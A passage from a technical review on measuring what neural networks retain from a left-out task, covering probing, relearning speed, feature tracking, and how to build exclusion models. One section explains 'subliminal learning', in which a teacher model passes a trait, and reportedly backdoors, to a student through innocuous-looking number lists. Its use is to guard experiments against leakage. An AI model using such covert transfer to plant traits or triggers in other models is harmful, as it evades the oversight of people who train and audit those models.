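Suppose the main model is better at recognizing trifles and the exclusion model is better at telling the two dogs apart. Their overall scores could be equal, making the exclusion difference zero even though the main model has kept specific knowledge about trifles.

Hewitt and colleagues found a similar problem in studies of language. To test whether a network represents parts of speech, researchers often compare a probe on the network's representation with a baseline probe on the word alone. The baseline does well because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A representation that captured only the part of speech of ambiguous words would score worse than the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

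Their solution, conditional probing, trains two probes. The first receives the baseline joined to the representation, and the second receives the baseline joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates what the representation adds to the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

In ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, the plain difference for coarse parts of speech was 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, which suggests that the second layer has lost information. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so much of the apparent loss was of information that the word alone already supplied. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, information that the word alone could not supply also lasted into deeper layers than the plain difference suggested. For named entities and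 sentiment, conditional probing did not change the trend.

The same method works with the exclusion model's representation as the baseline. The definitions above then split the exclusion difference in two:

$$\mathrm{EXC}^{\text{bits}}_{i,j} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i \to Y \mid R_i^{-j}) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R_i^{-j} \to Y \mid R_i)$$

The first term is what the main model adds to the exclusion model, and the second is what the exclusion model adds to the main model. A final difference near zero could mean both terms are near zero, or both are large and nearly equal. Hess and colleagues report only the plain difference in accuracy, so their results don't distinguish between the two cases.

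Conditional probing would need a control here. As with the ensemble, joining representations helps the probe by giving it more numbers, and two networks differ somewhat for random reasons even when trained on the same data. A researcher could measure how much these two factors help by joining the representations of two exclusion models that started from different random weights. Only improvement beyond that amount would be evidence of an effect from the task.

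Small values also need caution. With a linear family, the conditional value in theory can't be lower than the plain difference, because the probe can always ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits with conditional probing and 0.18 without. The reversal is tiny and must come from estimation error, but the final exclusion differences in a task stream may be just as small.

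### Relearning speed

The predictive family doesn't have to be linear. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a whole model, fine-tuned with no weights frozen, also fits the definition. In an exclusion comparison, using this family would remove the measured difference between the two models. They have the same architecture, so fine-tuning could in principle turn either one into any network in the same set, and the lowest loss in that set is the same for both. They may still differ in how much training they need to reach that loss.

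Usable information deliberately leaves this out. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, takes some account of it by counting the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the labels. Relearning speed measures it directly. The researcher trains a copy of each model on the task and records how long each takes to reach a chosen score. If the main model gets there sooner than the exclusion model, something from its earlier training on the task is still helping. (Researchers can also express such a difference as training compute.)

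Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used relearning to show how much output scores can miss. They built two pairs of small language models:

- In the language pair, the main model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The exclusion model trained only on the English.
- In the arithmetic pair, the main model trained on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The exclusion model trained for the same number of steps, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

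They then trained each main model to imitate its exclusion model, adjusting it until both gave nearly the same next-token probabilities on every kind of text, including Korean or multiplication and division. The remaining difference approached zero. From its outputs, the main model now appeared never to have learned the task.

Finally, they trained the imitating model and the exclusion model on the removed material for the same short period. The imitating model learned it much faster in both pairs, at every learning rate they tried.

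Lee and colleagues tested whether the imitation itself had prepared the main model for relearning, since it involved Korean text or multiplication problems. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the exclusion model in the same way. This model relearned at about the same speed as the exclusion model, so the imitating main model's speed must have come from the weights it had before the imitation began.

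Part of that advantage may have come from more training overall rather than from knowledge of the task. The imitating main model had more total training than either of the others, and in the language pair it had already trained on twice as many tokens as the exclusion model before the imitation started. But extra training on English or addition seems unlikely to explain so large an advantage in Korean or multiplication. A fully matched control would give the exclusion model the same amount of additional training on other material.

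The experiment shows that equal outputs are not evidence of equal knowledge, even when they match on the task itself and in every probability, which is a much stricter test than equal accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't run probes on the representations, so it is unclear whether a linear probe would have found the difference in knowledge that didn't show in the outputs.

The same thing happened with methods designed to remove a skill from a model. One of these lowered the main model's accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to about 1%, yet the model still relearned them quickly. Low scores alone would not have distinguished this model from one trained from random weights to imitate it, but the second model relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the exclusion model.

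An exclusion model matters more for relearning speed than for the other measures, because any network with good general features will learn a new task faster than a random one. Fast relearning alone is therefore no sign of earlier training on the task. Even with an exclusion model, the result depends on the training settings and on how relearning is scored, since one model may lead early and the other catch up. A network can also learn slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a learning rate that doesn't suit its current weights. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by trying a range of learning rates and taking the best result at each point. With image classifiers, both models should also start with a fresh last layer, or the main model will begin with an advantage unrelated to its representation.

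### Which features survive

All these measures give a single score for a whole task. Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens to individual features, using tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network do. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of which are close to zero for any given image. Each number often responds to one recognizable pattern, such as furry animals or red objects. A crosscoder does the same for several models at once, so a researcher can compare how each represents the same feature.

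Masip and colleagues describe a feature as an arrow in the representation, whose length is the feature's strength. They distinguish three kinds of damage. A feature can fade, so that its arrow gets shorter. It can overlap more with other features as its arrow turns towards theirs. Or it can remain readable while the last layer still reads it in the old way, which they call readout misalignment. Training a new last layer can repair misalignment, but fading and overlap can make the feature itself harder to read.

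They measure how cleanly a linear rule can read feature $k$ by its allocated capacity,

$$C_k = \frac{(\phi_k \cdot \phi_k)^2}{\sum_m (\phi_k \cdot \phi_m)^2}$$

where $\phi_k$ is the feature's arrow and the sum runs over all features, including $k$. Take two arrows of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. The capacity of each is 0.8. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, because the second now interferes more with it. If the arrows were at right angles, the capacity would stay at 1 until the feature vanished completely. Fading therefore does the most harm in a crowded representation.

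They then trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on five tasks in sequence, each with two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used a crosscoder to track the features from one saved copy of the network to the next. For each task, they picked the five features that best predicted the label and that the last layer relied on most. These features grew stronger while the network trained on their task and faded during later tasks, while overlap changed little.

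Masip and colleagues tested how much of the forgetting came from misalignment by building a new last layer that read these features in their current directions and gave each its original importance. This would have restored accuracy if misalignment were the only cause. Accuracy returned only for the first task, which shares features with the second, and improved only slightly for the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause in this network. In two earlier layers, however, features gained capacity as training went on. The researchers call all of these results preliminary because the experiment was small.

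Filus and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a ResNet-18. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the representation just after a task and kept it fixed. They counted a feature as active if it exceeded its own average on at least 5% of the task's training images. After the network had trained on later tasks, they ran the same autoencoder again and sorted the active features by what had happened to them:

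- *Retained* features were still active.
- *Seemingly deleted* features were no longer active.
- *Recovered* features became active again after a linear conversion of the new representation into the old one.
- *Decodable* features did not become active again, but a linear classifier could still predict them to some extent.
- *Lost* features were neither recovered nor predictable.

Many features that seemed deleted came back after the conversion. On a stream of two tasks with 20 classes each, the conversion reduced the share of deleted features to almost zero for LwF, which trains a network to preserve its old outputs. More features stayed deleted with plain training. In a stream of ten tasks, recovery weakened somewhat as more tasks followed. Accuracy on the old task recovered only partly, except with LwF. Filus and colleagues found no feature that met their definition of lost and conclude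 that much of what appears forgotten is hidden.

Filus and colleagues' threshold for "lost" makes that finding weaker than it sounds. They count a feature as lost only if the classifier that predicts it has an F1 score of exactly zero, meaning it never correctly identifies an image containing the feature. Random guessing does better, with an F1 score of about 0.17 if 10% of images contain the feature and half of all images are labeled positive at random. They acknowledge that a very low score may mean the feature is barely recoverable, and they report that some features were much harder to predict than others.

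The two studies also allowed different kinds of repair. Masip and colleagues reassembled five known features with fixed weights. Filus and colleagues fitted their conversion to the old task's training images, so it could strengthen faint features or build a substitute for a missing feature from several others. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, although the networks and datasets also differed.

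Both studies compare saved copies of one model, and neither includes an exclusion model. If a feature for long-haired dogs disappears after the sixth task and a linear conversion brings it back at the end of the stream, these comparisons can't show whether the network kept the feature or learned it again from later tasks.

To test whether the feature is specific to the task, a researcher could fit the same conversion from the exclusion model's final representation to the main model's representation just after the sixth task. If the feature appears with the exclusion model too, other tasks were enough to supply it. If it appears only with the main model, and does so in repeated runs, it is probably specific to the task. A crosscoder could make a similar comparison by including copies of both models and looking for features that are strong in the main model and almost absent from the exclusion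 model. Crosscoder features are approximations that depend on how the researcher sets up the tool, so the researcher would still need the probe score to show that a feature matters for the task.

The existing exclusion differences suggest what such a test might find. Hess and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, and with plain training their main model had almost none of its advantage over the exclusion model left by the end of the stream. An exclusion model might therefore also supply many of the features that Filus and colleagues recovered after plain training. Real retention is more plausible with LwF, which made features easiest to recover and was also the method with which Hess and colleagues' network kept some knowledge specific to the sixth task.

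## How to build the model that never saw the task

Leaving a task out removes what the network could have learned from it, but also shortens training and changes what the network trains on just before each later task. If the main model scores higher than the exclusion model, any of these changes could be part of the reason. A researcher can't hold everything else constant, so the best exclusion model depends on the research question.

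### Skip, replace, repeat or relabel

To train each exclusion model, Hess and colleagues skipped one task in the stream. Each task takes about 1,000 training steps (50 passes over 2,500 images, in batches of 128), so the main model trained for about 19,000 steps and each exclusion model for about 18,000.

The missing training steps matter little just after the task, when the differences were large, but they could matter at the end of the stream, when no difference was above 2.3 points. On the task outside the stream, the main model gained about a third of a point per task after the first. An exclusion model trained on one fewer task might therefore score about that much lower than the main model on any set of photographs, whatever the missing task contained.

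Replacing the task with another of the same size keeps the number of training steps the same. For example, the exclusion model can train on the twentieth task, which the stream never uses, in the sixth position. But the model also learns from the replacement. In the random order whose sixth task includes Newfoundlands and Salukis, the unused task consists of oranges, rhinoceros beetles, French bulldogs, bookshops and tobacco shops. An exclusion model trained on French bulldogs would probably learn something useful about other dogs, which would make the difference between the two models smaller. Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them.

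Extra passes over the remaining data also keep the number of steps the same, without adding new images. This works best when the data are shuffled, because if a researcher removes one of 20 equal tasks, the network sees each remaining image only about 5% more often. In a task stream, the researcher has to choose which tasks get the extra passes, and giving them all to the fifth task would fit the network more closely to that task. Lee and colleagues skipped the removed material in their language experiment and replaced it with more English text in their arithmetic experiment.

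Relabelling isolates the effect of the labels. The exclusion model trains on the same photographs of Salukis and trifles, but with labels unrelated to their content. No way of doing this is perfectly neutral. If each image keeps one random label throughout training, the network can lower its training error only by memorizing single images, which may damage its representation and make the correct labels look more valuable than they were. If the labels change at random on every pass, there is nothing to memorize, but using the images does little to lower the error. For a label-free method such as Barlow Twins, relabelling changes nothing, so the difference between the two models would be zero apart from random variation.

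Language models have no separate labels, because they learn to predict the same text they read. The closest equivalent is loss masking, in which the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares masking with full removal, which also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but Rathi and Radford point out that the model may still form useful representations of the tokens it reads.

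| Design | What the exclusion model trains on instead | Question it answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Nothing | How much did having this task in the stream help? | Shorter training |
| Replace | Another task of the same size | How much more did this task help than another would have? | New knowledge from the replacement |
| Repeat | The remaining data, more often | How much did this task help for the same amount of training? | More repetition |
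| Relabel | The same inputs with uninformative labels | How much did the correct labels help? | Possible damage from memorizing |

A researcher also has to check for settings that depend on a task's position. With SupCon, Hess and colleagues trained for 500 passes on the first task and 100 on each later one, so a researcher who skips the first task must decide whether the second should now get 500. Hess and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only the sixth and eleventh tasks. Their replay method gave old images more weight as the number of earlier tasks grew, so an exclusion model that counts one task fewer gives them slightly less weight. Their main experiments used a constant learning rate, but many training runs lower it gradually. In those runs, skipping a task changes the learning rate for all later tasks unless the researcher ties the rate to the task rather than to the step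 count.

### Branching from the main model

Hess and colleagues trained each exclusion model from scratch on the stream without task $j$. But the main model and the exclusion model go through the same training until task $j$, so a researcher can do this part once. Branching means loading a copy of the main model saved just before task $j$ and continuing with task $j+1$.

Branching also removes some random variation. Two networks trained separately on the same data end up somewhat different because they start from different random weights and process the images in a different order. A branched exclusion model has the same weights as the main model until the task begins, so chance events before that point can't cause a difference between them.

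Chance events later in training can still make the two models differ. A training program usually draws its random numbers from a single sequence, and it uses many of them to shuffle and crop the images of each task. If the exclusion model skips these draws, every later shuffle and crop will differ from the main model's. Restarting the sequence at the beginning of each task, from a seed assigned to that task, prevents this. The two models will still diverge, because they start the later tasks with different weights.

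Suppose a researcher wants an exclusion model for each of the 19 tasks. Training them separately takes 18 task trainings per model:

$$19 \times 18 = 342$$

With branching, the exclusion model for task $j$ needs only the $19-j$ tasks that come after it:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{19} (19-j) = 18 + 17 + \dots + 1 + 0 = 171$$

The main run adds 19 task trainings in both cases. The last task needs no extra training, because the main model's copy after task 18 is the exclusion model for task 19. Replacing or relabelling adds one training per exclusion model, which raises the totals to 361 and 190.

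Branching reduces training mostly for late tasks. For the first nine tasks alone, it would reduce the number of task trainings only from 162 to 126. Stopping each branch after at most five further tasks would cover all 19 tasks with 80 trainings. This would still capture most of the decline, since the differences fell quickly after each task.

The drawback is that all the branches from one main run share its early training, so they show only how much a task contributed in that run. A more general answer requires several main runs, each with its own branches.

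Branching doesn't help when the data are shuffled, because the material to be removed is spread over the whole run. A researcher could hold back one subject until the end of training and use the copy saved just before the model sees it as the exclusion model. But that would measure what the subject adds to a nearly finished model, which may be quite different from what it adds when it appears throughout training.

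### Order and position

The first task had by far the largest peak in the results of Hess and colleagues. This reflects being first rather than any particular images, because the classes in each position differed between runs. The Saluki task is sixth in one run, but in another the sixth task contains tile roofs, miniskirts, mixing bowls, worm fences and street signs. Averaging over the runs gives the typical contribution of a sixth task.

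To measure the contribution of the Saluki task itself, a researcher would keep its classes together and move it to different positions. One exclusion model can serve for every position, because the other 18 tasks always come in the same order. The researcher trains the exclusion model first, saving a copy before the first task and after each one, then trains each copy on the Saluki task and the remaining tasks. The exclusion model takes 18 task trainings and the 19 copies take $19 + 18 + \dots + 1 = 190$, for a total of 208. Training 19 separate main models and one exclusion model would take 379.

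The results would still depend on the order of the other tasks. A model learns less from a Saluki task after training on malamutes and golden retrievers than before.

### Tasks trained together

When a network trains on all its tasks at once, removing one changes what it can learn from the others. For example, a network that chooses among all 100 classes has to tell Salukis from malamutes and golden retrievers as well as from Newfoundlands. Without the Saluki task, it loses both the photographs of Salukis and the practice of telling other dogs from them. The difference on the Saluki test includes both losses, and the network may also become worse at recognizing golden retrievers. A researcher should therefore test the remaining tasks too.

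Training on all the data together can help even when it adds no new contrast between classes. Hess and colleagues call this the co-observation effect in their 2026 follow-up. They argue that a network tends to learn the simplest features that work for its current training data. If it trains on two parts of the data separately, it may learn a different shortcut for each and never learn a feature that works for both, so it would lack that feature even if it forgot nothing.

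The ensemble's lower scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet support this, because every part of the data had the same mix of classes. Training together also beat the ensemble when using two methods that don't need labels, scoring 73.5% against 71.3% with Barlow Twins and 62.6% against 59.8% with I-JEPA, which learns to predict hidden parts of an image. Its advantage persisted when the data was divided into eight or twelve parts instead of four.

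One objection is that the stored copies came from a network that was forgetting as it trained, so the later copies might have learned less than they could have. Hess and colleagues tested this by building the ensemble from networks trained to preserve their earlier outputs or representations. This ensemble did little or no better.

In these experiments, training on the data together added roughly two to four points beyond what the ensemble could reach. The final exclusion differences in the task stream were mostly smaller than this, so joint training could give quite different exclusion differences. But these experiments split the data without removing a task, so they don't show how much of such a difference would come from co-observation.

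A researcher could estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the contrast between classes by running the joint experiment twice. In one version the network chooses among all 100 classes, and in the other it has a separate last layer for each task and chooses among only that task's five classes. If removing the Saluki task lowers accuracy more in the first version, the extra drop probably comes from no longer having to tell Salukis from the classes in other tasks. The second version still includes any other benefit of training on the tasks together.

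### How removed data get back in

An exclusion model that has seen some of the task will score too high, which makes the task's contribution look too small. Pre-training can easily cause this. In one experiment, Hess and colleagues started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and they note that its images are almost the same kind of data as their task stream. An exclusion model that started from these weights could have seen Salukis during pre-training, even if the Saluki task was left out of its later training.

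Methods that reduce forgetting can also reintroduce the removed task. With replay, the memory must contain no images from that task. A branched exclusion model meets this condition if it also starts from a copy of the memory made before the task. The researcher should decide in advance what to do with the space this frees. Hess and colleagues stored a fixed number of images per class, so removing a task didn't change how many images they kept from the others. If the memory has a fixed total size, the exclusion model can store more images from every other task, which gives it an advantage.

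LwF needs similar care. If a researcher saves time by using copies of the main model to produce the answers that LwF preserves, the exclusion model learns from a network that was trained on the task. The same problem can arise with DER, a form of replay that stores the network's answers along with the old images.

Duplicates are a bigger problem with text from the web. If a collection contains five copies of an article and a researcher deletes one, both models still train on the article, and the difference between them will be close to zero however much they learned from it. To measure what the article contributed, the researcher has to remove every copy, including those with small changes.

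Even removing every document about a subject may leave fragments of it elsewhere. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, trained on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a writer quoting a French saying in the middle of an English sentence. Researchers could still get basic French out of it. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a page, with its French, or delete a lot of English to remove a few words. Rathi and Radford's solution is to filter single tokens. (A French phrase in an English page is leakage when the removed task is French, whereas English words that resemble French ones are knowledge that another task legitimately teaches.)

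Choices made before training can also carry information about the task. Suppose a researcher picks the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay that give the main model the best average score on all 19 tasks, including the sixth. The exclusion model then uses settings chosen partly for a task that its training is supposed to exclude, which might slightly improve its score on that task. But the settings also suit the main model's data better than its own, which might lower its score. It is hard to know in advance which effect is larger.

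Using the same settings for both models shows only what the data contributed under those settings. Tuning each exclusion model separately shows how well a model could have done without the task, but trying ten settings for every branch would raise the number of task trainings from 171 to 1,710. A compromise that takes less training is to tune the settings once, on data from neither the removed task nor the final test.

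### Data written by a model that knew the task

Filtering can also fail when another model has written some of the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a language model can acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which works like this:

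1. Instruct a language model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and the punctuation between them.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining lists without telling it to love owls.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

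In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student developed the teacher's preference for owls. This also happened when they trained the preference into the teacher instead of putting it in the instructions. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the student's standard instructions.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and the student came from the same starting model, but not when the two had started from different random weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output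 changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so in this sense the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, the outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument does not hold.

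*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. It found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its representation in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. The shift affects both what a model says about animals and which numbers it produces. Its effect on numbers differs from model to model, so a student with a different starting point from the teacher's can't easily recover the direction from the numbers.

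Newer experiments suggest that a shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students from a family of small language models called Pythia. They measured how much each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose above that of a control student, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column below covers only the students that beat every control:

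| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the bottom row, far more students beat every control than chance would explain, and one of them gained 61.1 points. Some of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues kept only those frequencies and drew the numbers independently, 40–92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% remained in OLMo, another model family.

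It is less clear how much this matters for an exclusion model. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues, however, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. Most of the evidence also concerns preferences, such as a taste for owls, which are much simpler than the ability to tell Salukis from Newfoundlands. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred capabilities and backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger).

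Still, transfer is strongest between models that share starting weights, as a branched exclusion model and the main model do. A researcher should therefore not train the exclusion model on anything the main model produced after training on the task, even if the content looks unrelated. This applies to replacement text and to the answers that LwF preserves. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student models generated ordinary text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The preference still transferred, and in fewer training steps than with lists of numbers.

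If a researcher can't avoid training on text written by a model, a control can estimate how much task knowledge the text leaks. The researcher trains one exclusion model on text from a model that was trained on the task, and another on text from a version of that model trained without it. If the first exclusion model does better on the task in repeated runs, its training text probably passed on some of the missing knowledge.

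## What a large, small or negative difference means

The exclusion difference measures a task's marginal contribution, which is what it added to everything else the model trained on. This can be much smaller than what the model learned from the task, because the difference excludes anything the model would have learned from other tasks anyway.

### Two tasks that teach the same thing

Suppose that tasks A and B both teach a network to recognize long fur, which it needs for task A's test. A researcher trains four networks and gives all of them that test:

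| Trained on | Score on A's test |
|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.80 |
| Only A | 0.79 |
| Only B | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

Leaving out A lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.79, so its exclusion difference is 0.01. Leaving out B also lowers the score by 0.01. Leaving out both lowers it by 0.20, so the sum of the separate differences, 0.02, understates what the two tasks contribute together. The sum is too low because leaving out one task barely changes the score as long as the other remains.

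The Shapley value divides a joint result among its contributors. Here, a task's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score across the possible orders of adding the tasks. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.60 to 0.79, a gain of 0.19, but if it comes second, it adds only 0.01. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.10. B's is also 0.10, and the two add up to the total gain of 0.20.

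With $m$ tasks, the Shapley value of task $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every possible set of the other tasks, including the empty set, and $v(S)$ is the score of a network trained on the tasks in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the tasks in $S$ come before $j$. The exclusion difference is the bracket for just one of these sets, the one that contains all the other tasks. (The orders are only a way of counting. Each network can still train on its tasks in the order of the stream.)

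The numbers in the example answer different questions:

| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | How much worse would the network do without A, if it kept B? |
| 0.19 | How much does A teach a network that has trained on neither task? |
| 0.20 | How much do A and B contribute together? |
| 0.10 | What is A's share of the joint contribution? |

Somebody deciding whether to drop A needs the exclusion difference, while somebody paying the suppliers of the data might prefer the Shapley value. Both depend on which other tasks are included. If a third task taught the same feature, the exclusion differences would fall to almost zero and each Shapley value to about 0.07. Shapley values also take far more training. With 19 tasks there are 524,288 possible sets, so a researcher would have to estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which tasks can be added.

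### Unique, redundant and synergistic knowledge

What two tasks contribute to a test can be of three kinds. Unique knowledge comes from only one of them. Redundant knowledge comes from either, so a network needs only one of the two. Synergistic knowledge requires both, like the answer to a puzzle when each task supplies half the clues. The next table shows a pure case of unique and of synergistic knowledge beside the example above, which is almost purely redundant:

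| Kind | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Exclusion difference of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Unique | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Synergistic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In all three cases, leaving out both tasks reduces performance by 0.20. The exclusion difference omits redundant knowledge and counts synergistic knowledge in full for each task. In the bottom row, A and B each have a difference of 0.20, which adds up to 0.40, twice their joint contribution. The Shapley value is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the three kinds of knowledge.

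To do that, a researcher also needs the scores of networks trained without B. The exclusion difference of A is what A teaches on its own plus an interaction term:

$$v(AB) - v(B) = \bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The second bracket is the interaction, which is −0.18 in the redundant case, 0 in the unique case and +0.20 in the synergistic case. It is only a net figure, because two tasks can overlap in some ways and complement each other in others, and these effects can cancel out.

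Tasks can also be redundant for a test even if they teach different features. If a network learns about fur from task A and muzzle shape from task B, either might be enough to tell Salukis from Newfoundlands. A test with photographs of clipped dogs could give a different result.

The term "task-specific" is slightly misleading because the exclusion difference includes synergistic knowledge, which neither the excluded task nor the other tasks could supply alone.

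### Two studies that left out real tasks

In *EEGJev*, Hou and Yamada (2026) trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about EEG recordings from 19 public datasets. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. For two of the tasks, they removed all the questions about the task from every stage of training, retrained the network and tested it on those questions.

The first task was to tell whether people in a virtual-reality experiment had their eyes open or closed. Seven other datasets contain questions about eye state. The second task was to tell whether a person was looking at a man's or a woman's face, which no other dataset covers. Guessing gives about 50% on both.

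| | Eye state | Gender of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the task | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Trained without the task | 78.9% | 51.7% |
| Difference | 4.2 points | 30.4 points |
| Three runs without the task | 80.8%, 76.7%, 79.2% | 60.3%, 48.4%, 46.5% |
| People in the test | 5 | 14 |
| Questions in the test | 240 | 3,909 |

The eye-state questions from this dataset were largely redundant. When people close their eyes, brain waves of 8 to 13 cycles per second usually get stronger at the back of the head, and Hou and Yamada found this pattern in 33 of the 34 participants they checked. A network can learn this pattern from any of the other seven datasets. Removing the eye-state questions from all the datasets at once might have lowered the score much further, as in the example with A and B, but Hou and Yamada did not test this.

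The sizes of these differences are uncertain. The three runs without the eye-state task differ by up to 4.1 points, about as much as the exclusion difference, and the test covers only five people. For the gender of the face, even the best run without the task scored almost 22 points below the network trained on it, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Hou and Yamada conclude that transfer from other tasks is possible, but draw no conclusion about how often it happens.

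The test also used the network's own answers rather than a probe. The network reads the possible answers as text, so it doesn't need a separate last layer for each task, but it must still connect an unfamiliar question with the right part of the signal. Its representation may therefore contain information about the face that the network never learned to use for this question. A linear probe could have tested for that information.

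Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2026), in *GenFAR*, used 49,246 brain scans and 17 tasks, such as predicting a person's age or whether they had high blood pressure. For each task, they trained networks on the other tasks, excluding the scans in the left-out task's data. They then froze those networks and trained a small new network to solve the left-out task from the frozen networks' features.

The study compared the result with a network trained on the missing task alone, whereas an exclusion difference would compare it with a network trained on all 17 tasks. The design therefore shows whether the other tasks can replace the missing one, but not what the missing task adds to them.

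In the better of two versions, features learned from other tasks beat direct training on all seven yes-or-no tasks and on six of the ten tasks with a numerical answer. For high blood pressure, the score was 0.793 with these features and 0.640 with direct training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The directly trained network had at most 8,000 scans to learn from, while the networks trained on other tasks had learned from many more, so its lower score doesn't mean that learning about blood pressure harmed it.

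The clearest exception was the Boston Naming Test, in which people name pictured objects. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.798 with direct training and 0.628 with features from other tasks. This suggests that a model learns something about the brain from the naming test that it doesn't learn from the other tasks. But with fewer than about 500 scans for the naming test, the features from other tasks gave better predictions. How well these features can replace direct training therefore also depends on how much data there is for the task.

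### Checking whether a large difference is specific

A large exclusion difference can consist mostly of general knowledge. Just after the first task in a stream, the exclusion model still has random weights, so the difference includes everything the main model has learned about photographs in general, such as how to detect edges and textures. This helps explain why the first task had by far the largest peak in Hess and colleagues' results.

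A researcher can check for this by giving the same two models tests for other tasks. Write $k$ for the task being tested and $j$ for the task left out:

$$\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j \to k} = \mathrm{LP}^{f}_{i,k} - \mathrm{LP}^{f^{-j}}_{i,k}$$

When $k = j$, this is the usual exclusion difference. The other values require new probes but no further training of the two models.

Suppose that leaving out the Saluki task lowers a model's score by 13 points on the task's own test, 5 points on a test with other dog breeds and 1 point on a test with shops and fruit. Of the 13 points, about 1 would then reflect general knowledge of photographs, about 4 knowledge of dogs and about 8 knowledge specific to the task. These figures are rough because a point represents different amounts of knowledge on easy and hard tests. The tests should at least have the same number of classes and leave both models room to improve.

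This check works best on tasks that neither model has trained on. The main model may have forgotten some of an earlier task in the stream while training on task $j$, which would hide some of its general advantage. Using several unseen tasks also makes the result less likely to depend on one that happens to resemble task $j$.

The earlier comparison between the first task's own test and the task outside the stream was a rough check of this kind. It suggested that most of the first task's peak came from general knowledge.

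In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough version of this check on language models. They trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 points of grammar. Each test item paired a correct sentence, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", with an incorrect one, such as the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

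For each of 15 grammatical constructions, they estimated which sentences had helped the model most, and removed the top 60,000 that did not contain the construction. They then retrained the model with the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on all 15 constructions. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the targeted construction and 0.3 on the others. The average drop was 2.2 points for related constructions and 0.4 for unrelated ones.

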